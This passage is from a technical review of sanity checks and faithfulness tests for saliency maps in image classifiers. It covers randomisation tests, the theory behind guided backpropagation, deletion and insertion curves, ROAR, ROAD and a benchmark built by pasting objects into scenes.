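| Integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the digit stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changed | Changed visibly, but still marked most of the digit |

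SmoothGrad also changed substantially in the label test. Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, hardly changed in the weight test.

One example used a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray. Its guided backpropagation map looked almost identical to the map from a network with completely random weights. A doctor who saw only the second map would have had no reason to suspect that the network was useless.

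Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled this output most closely, and they also changed least in the tests.

The "hardly changed" result for guided backpropagation in the table is partly due to a software error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, repeated the weight test on VGG-16 and got different maps from those in the original study. They confirmed a bug in the original code that had kept the maps identical even after the randomisation reached the early layers. In their own results, the maps still stayed identical when only the last layer was random. This is a serious failure because the last layer turns the network's features into class scores. Randomising its weights makes the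 classification meaningless, so a map that explains the classification should change.

### Integrated gradients and the input multiplier

With a black reference image, integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average slope by that pixel's value. The table shows the result for four pixels in two networks with unrelated slopes.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
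| Average slopes, network A | 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Average slopes, network B | −1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Map, network A | 0 | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| Map, network B | 0 | 0 | −2 | 20 |

Both maps are blank on the left and strongest on the right, like the image. If we take absolute values, the pixels have the same order in both maps and the rank correlation is 1, but if we keep the signs, the order is reversed and the correlation is −1.

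The results for Inception v3 were similar. The signed rank correlation for integrated gradients fell to zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers, but the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several more stages of randomisation. They warn that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation.

According to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied that the method passes the weight test if the signs of its values are kept, meaning that the values do depend on the trained weights. The warning still applies to anyone who judges the map by eye, especially if it shows absolute values.

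Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed integrated gradients with and without the multiplier. They randomised an Inception network from the top down. Without the multiplier, the maps looked random from the third stage onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was about half as high as with it. They used at most ten images, but the difference was large. In a label test on MNIST, the digit stayed visible with the multiplier and almost disappeared without it.

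They then tested a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The maps changed as soon as they randomised the top layer, with or without the multiplier. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers with no visible pattern, and the experimenters summed the map's values over that list to get one score per word. The multiplier therefore could not make the map resemble a recognisable image.

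Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing a map with and without the multiplier to see how much of its structure comes from the image. The version without the multiplier is best used as a check, because its values no longer add up to the change in the model's output.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

The bird's outline appears in an integrated gradients map because the method multiplies by the image. Guided backpropagation has no such step, so its maps must resemble the photograph for another reason. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain the resemblance by analysing a small network with random weights, made up of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer that produces the class scores.

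1. Each filter covers a small patch of the image at a time. Its ReLU is active only if the filter's response to the patch is positive. The active filters are therefore those that resemble the patch at least slightly.
2. The filters are random in every other respect, so their differences cancel and the average of the active ones looks like the patch.
3. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies each active filter by the slope arriving from above before adding them up. In a random network these slopes are negative as often as positive, so the resemblance cancels too and the result is noise.
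4. Guided backpropagation sets the negative slopes to zero. It adds up the remaining filters with positive weights only, so the sum looks like the patch again.
5. The patches overlap and cover the whole image. Putting each sum back in its place redraws the photograph.

The second step has an exact form. Write y for the patch and ‖y‖ for its length as a vector. If the weights w come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c, and inactive filters count as zero, then

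average of w over all filters = (c / √(2π)) × y / ‖y‖

This is the patch itself, rescaled.

Take a patch of two pixels, the left one bright and the right one dark, or (1, 0). Suppose the filters (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7) are active. They add up to (2.4, 0), a brighter copy of the patch. The table shows how the result changes with different slopes from the layers above.

| Slopes for the three filters | Ordinary backpropagation | Guided backpropagation |
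|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1 | (−0.4, 0) | (1, 0) |
| −1, 1, 1 | (0.4, 0) | (1.4, 0) |
| 1, 1, −1 | (1, 1.4) | (1.7, 0.7) |

In the first and third rows, ordinary backpropagation gives the dark pixel the higher value. Guided backpropagation can't do this with these filters, whatever the slopes are. The slopes carry all the information about the class, but they have little effect on how its map looks.

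The argument also depends on the filters being small. A 3 by 3 filter over three colours has only 27 weights, and Nie and colleagues calculate that roughly a thousand filters are enough to recover a patch with an error below 0.1. A neuron connected to the whole image would have 150,528 weights, and far more neurons would be needed for the differences to cancel. When they tested this, guided backpropagation gave only noise for a network of 4,096 fully connected neurons. Even with a smaller image and 70,000 neurons, it recovered the image less well than for a convolutional network with 64 filters.

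Training changes the result because the filters are no longer random. Filters in the first layer of a trained network respond mostly to edges, so a patch of plain sky activates few of them and is blank in the map. Later layers remove more patches, leaving mainly the edges of prominent objects.

Nie and colleagues compared guided backpropagation maps with the output of a basic edge detector that subtracts from each pixel its left-hand neighbour. The two looked much alike, but guided backpropagation left out some of the background. Its maps can fairly be described as looking like an edge detector's output, but training does affect them. In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation reproduced every fine detail of a photograph of a cat, whereas in the trained network it omitted some of them.

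Guided backpropagation maps hardly depend on the class. In the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, the maps for different neurons are nearly identical. The map for a class is a sum of these maps with positive weights, so choosing another class only changes the proportions in which they are mixed.

Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The two maps differed far more with vanilla gradients than with guided backpropagation. They also made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda that caused VGG-16 to classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

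They then built partly trained networks. When the convolutional layers were trained and the fully connected layers were random, guided backpropagation gave almost the same map as for the fully trained network. This agrees with what Sixt and colleagues saw when they randomised the last layer. Randomising only the first convolutional layer made the map blurry.

Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity to later layers in several other methods with altered backward rules, including common forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, but the cause is different. Many of these rules pass back only positive contributions, which amounts to multiplying a long chain of matrices with no negative entries. The product turns almost any starting point into the same pattern, so the choice of class changes little more than the map's overall scale. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM avoid this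 problem because they use the ordinary gradient.

### Whether the test images decide the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a trained network and a random one can produce similar maps even if the saliency method is sound. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a random network's map may mark the digit because there is nothing else to mark, and the right map for a trained network marks it too. They think the same problem may extend to ImageNet, where most photographs show one object near the centre.

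They designed tasks for which the right map should look different from a random network's:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- They put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, with only one of them determining the label. A network trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy.

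The vanilla gradient and guided backpropagation both passed this test. For the pair of pictures showing an espresso and a baboon, the trained network's maps marked only the espresso, which determined the label. Maps from a random network and from a network trained on ImageNet but not on the pairs marked both pictures.

This is good evidence that guided backpropagation depends on the model to some extent, although it consists of example maps without similarity scores. It doesn't contradict the finding about the last layer, because training on the pairs can also change the early layers, which guided backpropagation depends on. If the convolutional layers learned to ignore baboons, the baboon would disappear from the map regardless of which class the map was for. A harder test would randomise only the last layer of the trained network.

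Yona and Greenfeld conclude more generally that if both methods can pass, the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other and may be too weak to distinguish between most of the methods in use.

### Noise, similarity scores and what stays the same

Binder and colleagues started from two tests that gave conflicting results for guided backpropagation. It does badly in the weight test. But when they replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of each image with blurred copies, one after another, the network's output fell more with guided backpropagation's rankings than with those of the vanilla gradient or integrated gradients. They give two reasons for thinking that the weight test is partly at fault.

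The first reason concerns the similarity measures. For one small window in maps A and B, SSIM is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average value in the window, σ² the variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Unless the maps are negatively correlated, the score is lowest when their covariance is zero, as it is for unrelated noise. A program that ignored the network and printed new random numbers each time would therefore get the best possible result. Binder and colleagues prove the same for rank correlation and for squared differences. Since vanilla gradient maps are noisy, some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be due to noise.

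The formula also has the opposite weakness. If a window is blank in both maps, every μ and σ is zero and the score is 1, so blank areas make two maps look similar. This may explain why Grad-CAM's ImageNet maps in the original study had SSIM scores about as high as guided backpropagation's, although Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing.

The second reason is that randomising from the top down leaves much of the network unchanged. Suppose the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake. The score then can't depend on that patch, whether the weights in the upper layers are trained or random, so a faithful map has to leave it blank in both cases.

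Strong features also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron has random weights and equal numbers of strong and weak inputs, with every strong input at least ten times as large as any weak one. There is at most about a 3% chance that both groups raise the neuron's value and the weak group raises it more. The places in the image that produce strong features are therefore likely to stay prominent in the map.

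Randomising a layer sometimes hardly changes the network's output. ResNets have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed closely correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

All this shows that a good map may keep some of its structure, but I'd say it doesn't clear guided backpropagation.

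Randomising the last layer of VGG-16 changes all the class scores, so the relative weight of the features in a map should also change somewhat. Sixt and colleagues found no such change in the guided backpropagation maps. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation affects a map at all, but they object to using the similarity scores to rank the methods that pass.

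The contradiction between the two tests also has a simpler explanation. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, point out that guided backpropagation gives high values to pixels that activate many neurons. Hiding those pixels disrupts the network's decision, even if the map would be the same for any other class.

Binder and colleagues suggest fixing the test either by comparing the maps only at pixels to which the unrandomised layers respond, or by leaving out the part of the map that comes through skip connections. They concede that such fixes are hard to define in general and may have to differ between network designs, whereas the original test works on any network.

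### How the weights are randomised

The result also depends on what replaces the trained weights. The proof by Nie and colleagues assumes random weights drawn from a normal distribution. Zheng and colleagues show that guided backpropagation redraws the image under a weaker condition, that the random filters are equally likely to point in any direction.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by drawing each weight uniformly from the range −1 to 1. Such filters favour some directions, for the same reason that a square extends further towards its corners than its sides. The maps resembled the image much less than they did with normally distributed weights, and their colours were distorted. Adebayo and colleagues had also tried uniformly distributed weights and reported that their results did not change. The two findings may be compatible, because Adebayo's team compared each new map with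 the trained network's map, while Zheng's team compared it with the photograph.

Deleting weights changed guided backpropagation maps more than randomising them did. When Zheng and colleagues set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer, the maps lost much of their content. Guided backpropagation is therefore sensitive to some changes in the upper layers, but not to randomised weights, because enough random filters together still reproduce whatever activated them.

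Zheng and colleagues computed maps from only the weakest tenth of the active neurons in a layer. In the upper layers, these maps were practically the same as maps computed from the strongest tenth. This counts against part of the explanation by Binder and colleagues, that strong features kept the maps stable, because maps computed from weak features alone should then look different.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation shows the information from the image that the network uses, and that its values shouldn't be read as scores for each pixel. It could therefore help check whether the early layers have discarded something important. It doesn't explain why the network chose "greyhound" over "soup bowl", since the map would be nearly the same for both.

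### What a pass or a fail allows one to conclude

If randomising part of a network changes the class scores but not the map, the map can't explain what that part computes. For guided backpropagation on VGG-16, this means the map can't explain why the network chose a particular class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy from July 2026, still uses guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails such checks because it modifies the backward rule.

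Before rejecting a method on these grounds, the experimenter should confirm that the class scores changed, because they may not in a network with skip connections. The images should also contain something besides the object, so that the right map isn't the same for both networks. Given the bug in the original study, the experimenter should also check that the software recomputes the map with the new weights.

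Passing a randomisation test shows only that something in the map varies with the weights or with chance. A program that prints random numbers would pass, and so would a method that used the trained weights arbitrarily and marked the wrong part of every image. A faithful map must pass if the randomisation changed what the right map would be, but passing is never enough to show that a map is faithful.

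The most useful version of the test for checking a single map also takes the least computation. The user randomises only the last layer, recomputes the map a few times with different random weights, and compares the results with the original map, keeping the sign of each value. The user then restores the trained weights and computes the map for an unrelated class. If the map hardly changes in either case, it shouldn't be used to explain why the model chose its answer.

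## Testing a map by removing the pixels it ranks highest

A saliency map can pass every randomisation test and still mark the wrong part of the image. Removal tests can detect this, because hiding the pixels a classifier used should lower its score for the predicted class more than hiding other pixels would.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels from highest to lowest in the map.
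2. Replace the top few per cent with a neutral value, such as grey, and record the probability the network now gives to its original answer.
3. Continue down the ranking until no original pixels are left.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. Suppose a network labels a photograph "greyhound" with probability 0.9, and the experimenter removes the pixels in four equal steps.

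| Order of removal | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The map's ranking | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Random | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.54 |

Each step contributes the average of the probabilities at its two ends. For the map these averages are 0.65, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and their mean gives an area of 0.29. This area is hard to interpret without the 0.54 for comparison, because a less confident network that started at 0.45 and fell in the same proportions would have an area of about 0.14, although the ranking was no better.

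The insertion test instead starts from a blank or heavily blurred image and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first. The probability should rise early, so a larger area under the probability curve indicates a better map.

### Two orders of removal

Deletion removes the most relevant pixels first. An experimenter can also remove the least relevant first, and if the map is good, the probability then stays high for as long as possible. This is the insertion test in reverse, provided both use the same replacement value, because restoring only the top-ranked quarter of the pixels gives the same image as removing the bottom-ranked three quarters.

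Schulz and colleagues remove pixels in both orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, because the first order alone can give misleading scores. Neural networks are sensitive to small, carefully placed changes, so a map can score well by highlighting pixels whose removal disrupts the network, whether or not they contain evidence for the class. Removing the least relevant pixels first tests whether the remaining pixels are enough for the classification.

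In the study by Elliott and colleagues, a control map did well on deletion but badly on insertion, so the pixels it marked could disrupt the network's decision but couldn't support it. The control was their own method with no limit on how much the tiny change to the image could alter the network's middle layers. Its deletion area was 0.10, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 0.11, but its insertion area was 0.42, the worst of all the maps they tested.

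Schulz and colleagues combine the two orders into a *degradation score*, the area between the two curves, which is zero for a random ranking. If the greyhound's probability were 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0 as the least relevant pixels were removed first, the area under that curve would be 0.69 and the area between the curves 0.40. They also rescale the probabilities so that 1 is the network's average for intact images and 0 is its average for fully degraded ones.

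### How the four methods score

Schulz and colleagues ran the test on the full ImageNet validation set. They removed square tiles instead of single pixels, ranking each tile by the sum of the map's values inside it. Higher scores are better.

| Method | ResNet-50, 8 × 8 tiles | ResNet-50, 14 × 14 tiles | VGG-16, 8 × 8 tiles | VGG-16, 14 × 14 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.510 | 0.517 |
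| Guided backpropagation | 0.491 | 0.515 | 0.460 | 0.493 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.485 | 0.502 | 0.438 | 0.455 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.424 | 0.420 | 0.453 |
| Vanilla gradient, absolute values | 0.287 | 0.305 | 0.326 | 0.362 |
| Vanilla gradient, with signs | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.555 | 0.576 |

The four methods rank in the same order in every column, whereas their order varied when the same study scored them against bounding boxes. All four beat the vanilla gradient.

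The signed gradient does no better than chance, probably because positive and negative slopes within a tile largely cancel when added up. A tile full of influential pixels can therefore have a sum near zero. Using tiles probably also makes maps track changes in the class score more closely. In a related test, Schulz and colleagues hid random sets of pixels and checked whether the map's total over each set matched the fall in the class score. With single pixels, the correlations were all below about 0.1 and differed little between methods. With 8 by 8 tiles, they reached about 0.3.

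Elliott and colleagues measured deletion and insertion separately on 5,000 validation images with VGG-19. They deleted pixels by turning them mid-grey and inserted them into a blurred copy of the photograph. They give no scores for SmoothGrad or integrated gradients.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.14 | 0.57 |
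| Vanilla gradient | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Difference between the photograph and a blurred copy | 0.14 | 0.59 |

Grad-CAM also performs best here. The control in the last row marks edges and fine texture without using the network. It does as well as guided backpropagation on deletion and slightly better on insertion.

### Why guided backpropagation does well

Guided backpropagation ranks second of the four methods in the degradation test, but its maps hardly change when the last layer of VGG-16 is randomised. Both results can be right because the two tests detect different failures.

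The marked pixels activate many neurons, so hiding them lowers the network's score for almost any label, including the one the removal test tracks. The blurred-copy control shows that a map can do as well without any information about the network. A good result on a removal test is therefore evidence that the marked pixels affect the output, but much weaker evidence that the map explains why the network chose one class over another.

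This also means that a random ranking is too easy a control. An edge detector is a better one, and so is the same method's map for an unrelated class. If removing the pixels ranked highest by the "soup bowl" map lowers the probability of "greyhound" as quickly as removing those ranked highest by the "greyhound" map, the score doesn't depend on which class the map was made for.

### The problem with damaged images

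A photograph with grey patches is unlike any image the network was trained on. When the probability falls, the cause may be that the removed pixels were evidence for the class, or only that the network performs poorly on images with grey patches.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs classified 76.68% of intact images correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. A new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way classified 63.53% of the altered images correctly. Most of the information needed for the task had survived, but the original network couldn't use it.

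They also built an artificial task with 16 input numbers, only four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative numbers first. When they removed these numbers without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained it, accuracy held steady until all 12 had been removed.

### Removing and retraining

ROAR (remove and retrain) tests saliency maps by retraining the network on damaged images. The experimenter computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the damaged training images and measures its accuracy on the damaged test images. If the maps found the important pixels, the new network should do badly.

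Hooker and colleagues removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels from the images in three datasets: ImageNet, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). They trained five networks for each condition. The table gives the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels. Lower accuracy indicates a better map.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
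| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Vanilla gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |

Three well-known methods did worse than a random ranking of pixels, and ordinary SmoothGrad on the vanilla gradient did worse still. With the 90% of pixels it ranked highest removed, accuracy was 83.14% on Food 101 and 65.02% on Birdsnap, within two points of the accuracy on intact images. Removing the pixels ranked highest by Squared SmoothGrad, which squares each noisy map before averaging, left the model almost unable to do the task.

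Part of the failure comes from the signs of the pixel values. For the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, the test ranks pixels from the most positive value to the most negative, so it removes strongly negative pixels last. Squaring a single map ranks its pixels by absolute value instead. This made all three methods slightly better than random, and guided backpropagation improved by 8.43 percentage points. The signed ranking therefore puts the vanilla gradient at a disadvantage, because people usually display it in absolute values.

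Signs don't explain the drop to 11%, though. Hooker and colleagues noticed that squared SmoothGrad tends to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods remove pixels scattered across the image. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a retrained network can recover much of what scattered missing pixels contained, but not when a whole object such as a dog is missing. A map's ROAR score may therefore depend on whether its highest-ranked pixels form one connected region, as well as on whether it ranks the pixels correctly.

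Results for Grad-CAM, which Hooker and colleagues left out, fit this explanation. Both studies that added it used CIFAR-10, a set of images only 32 pixels square, because retraining takes a lot of computation. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM far outperformed most of the other methods, and integrated gradients did poorly despite the axioms it satisfies. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM was among the best methods, while removing up to 70% of the pixels, starting with those that integrated gradients or guided backpropagation ranked highest, caused no loss of accuracy. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM's smooth maps gave it an advantage. When they smoothed the maps of their own method, its score rose to about Grad-CAM's level.

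*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that blurring a map generally improves its ROAR score. Blurring adds no information about the network, so the improvement can't come from showing more accurately what the network used.

### A different network, and a mask that gives the answer away

*GANMEX* (2020) points out that because ROAR retrains the network, it tests a series of new networks, so its results are more informative about which features matter in the dataset than about the network being explained.

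If a classifier recognises horses only by a watermark, a faithful map marks only the watermark. ROAR removes the watermark and trains a new network, which learns to recognise the horse itself. Accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful map fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may hold up when two features carry the same information, and say that removing more pixels will reveal this as a sudden drop. This helps if the map ranks the horse's pixels next, but a faithful map need not, because the original classifier didn't use them.

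A second objection is that the holes left by the removed pixels can reveal the label. Suppose the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A good map marks the object, so the holes appear on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The retrained network can predict the label from the position of the holes, so its accuracy stays high, which counts against the map.

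Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this happens with real images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which are black-and-white pictures showing which pixels a map had selected. For some maps the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

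They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the damaged image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would add to the damaged image, and it offsets the second. If every missing pixel has the same grey value, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the information leaked through the mask.

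### ROAD

Rong and colleagues reduce the leak by making the removed pixels hard to detect. They replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving a weight of 1/6 to each of the four that share a side with it and 1/12 to each of the four diagonal ones. If the neighbours that share a side have the value 120 and the diagonal ones 60, the missing pixel becomes 4 × 120/6 + 4 × 60/12 = 100. Where neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averaged pixels.

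One study compared eight maps based on integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. When removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour, the ranking of the maps from removing the most relevant pixels first was essentially unrelated to the ranking from removing the least relevant first, with a rank correlation of −0.01. With the new method of filling in removed pixels, the correlation was 0.61. Under the fixed colour, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad was the worst of four variants when the most relevant pixels were removed first and the best when the least relevant were removed first. With the new filling, it was the best in both orders.

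The new filling also made retraining nearly unnecessary. The rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, up from 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues therefore drop retraining and call the resulting test ROAD (remove and debias). Scoring one method took 33 seconds instead of about 65 minutes. ROAD also again tests the network that the map is supposed to explain, rather than a retrained one.

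ROAD doesn't remove every bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found that blurring a map improved its ROAD score too in most comparisons. ROAD fills a large hole from its edges, which leaves a smooth patch with no detail, so removing a connected region still destroys more detail than removing the same number of scattered pixels.

### How consistent the verdicts are

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested whether removal tests give consistent results. They used one CIFAR-10 network, an edge detector and four saliency methods, of which this report compares only the vanilla gradient. They removed pixels from highest-ranked to lowest and in reverse, replacing them with either the average colour or random colours.

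The ranking of methods nearly reversed when the least relevant pixels were removed first instead of the most relevant. Multiplying the gradient by the image was the best method when the most relevant pixels were removed first and replaced with the average colour, and the worst when the least relevant were removed first. The edge detector was among the best in that second order. It gives low values to plain areas such as sky, and replacing sky with an average colour removes very little information. Changing the replacement altered the ranking only when the most relevant pixels were removed first.

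Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether the methods kept the same ranking from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest here was 0.48. The average scores were very precise because the test set had 10,000 images, but they were a poor guide to which method would do best on any particular image. The researchers stress that these figures come from one small network and show only that the problem can occur.

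Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found similar problems when they tested seven kinds of map on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. In a transformer, attention masking can also remove a patch. It excludes the patch from the network's calculations, so the patch needs no replacement value. The table gives deletion areas for three of the maps and a random ranking. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention patterns across layers with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

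| Map | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |

With black patches, a random ranking did about as well as any map. The patches were far darker than anything in a real scan, so the first few probably disrupted the network's output wherever they were placed. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beat the random ranking by 0.176, so a test that used only black patches would have wrongly suggested that none of the maps worked.

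Which method came first depended on smaller choices in the test. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied on the full deletion curve with attention masking, but Rollout led over the first 30% of patches and Grad-CAM led on insertion. These differences were within the margin of error.

The study also compared class-specific maps with versions averaged over all three classes. Averaging raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, so its good score depended on the class. The averaged version also used absolute gradients, which may account for some of the change. The test set had only 116 scans and the network classified 57% of them correctly, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over to other networks, but the effect of black patches is a more general concern.

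In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) found a similar split for networks that label every pixel of an image. Maps made by hiding regions one at a time did better on deletion, while the broad maps of a Grad-CAM variant did better on insertion.

### Transformers on ImageNet

Grad-CAM led the removal tests on ResNet-50 and the VGG networks, but not in a recent comparison on transformers. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) tested Grad-CAM and integrated gradients on the transformers ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, the second of which has larger patches. They used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged the results over black, grey and blurred replacements. They also repeated the test on ViT-B/16 with a protocol from earlier work. That protocol uses 5,000 images that the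 network classifies with high confidence, with black replacements for deletion and blurred ones for insertion.

| Network and protocol | Grad-CAM, deletion | Grad-CAM, insertion | Integrated gradients, deletion | Integrated gradients, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, all images | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.186 | 0.554 |
| ViT-B/32, all images | 0.234 | 0.529 | 0.190 | 0.554 |
| ViT-B/16, confident images | 0.241 | 0.737 | 0.222 | 0.741 |

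Integrated gradients scores better than Grad-CAM in every row, but the size of its lead depends on the protocol. On ViT-B/16, its lead in insertion area minus deletion area is 0.16 under the first protocol and 0.02 under the second. Grad-CAM's scores also depend on which of its many transformer versions the software computes, and it was one of the two best methods in the MRI study, which also used a transformer.

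Schinagl and colleagues' own method trains a second network to draw maps that minimise the deletion area and maximise the insertion area. On ViT-B/16 it reached a deletion area of 0.138 and an insertion area of 0.611, and a few extra optimisation steps for each image improved these to 0.122 and 0.649. During training they ranked regions rather than single pixels, because a network that chose individual pixels could learn to exploit weaknesses of the classifier instead of finding evidence. The same weaknesses gave the control map in the study by Elliott and colleagues its good deletion score.

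For a method trained this way, a good deletion or insertion score shows mainly that the training worked. Schinagl and colleagues accept that these scores are only proxies for the quality of an explanation, and they also report ROAD scores, on which their method ranked first of the four they compared. ROAD is a fairer check because they didn't train on it, but it still removes pixels in ranked order, so a map that exploits something common to all removal tests could do well on ROAD too.

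## Testing a map when the evidence the model uses is known

Removal tests evaluate a map by how the classifier responds to damaged images, but the damage itself may cause the response. Some researchers therefore set up cases where they know in advance what the map should show. They plant a cue in the training data, or prevent part of the image from affecting the class score, and then check what the map highlights.

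Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. If every cancer scan in a training set has a timestamp in the corner, the network may rely on the timestamp, the tumour or both, so a map that doesn't highlight the timestamp could be right. The experiments differ mainly in how well they establish that the network uses the planted cue, which determines how much a bad score counts against a map.

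### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 images for each pairing of ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene, for a total of 100,000 images, each with an object label and a scene label. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

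Every object appears equally often in every scene, so knowing the object does not help identify the scene. Yang and Kim confirmed this by removing either the object or the scene from the test images and measuring accuracy, which would be 10% from guessing.

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
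| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The same dog is therefore essential to the object network and nearly irrelevant to the scene network. Yang and Kim averaged each network's saliency map over the object's pixels, then subtracted the scene network's average from the object network's. They used the difference because a method that always outputs zeros would get a perfect score if they checked only that the scene network's map ignored the dog. Among the saliency methods they tested, Grad-CAM had the largest difference, followed by SmoothGrad. Only TCAV scored higher, but it produces no map. It measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user defines in advance.

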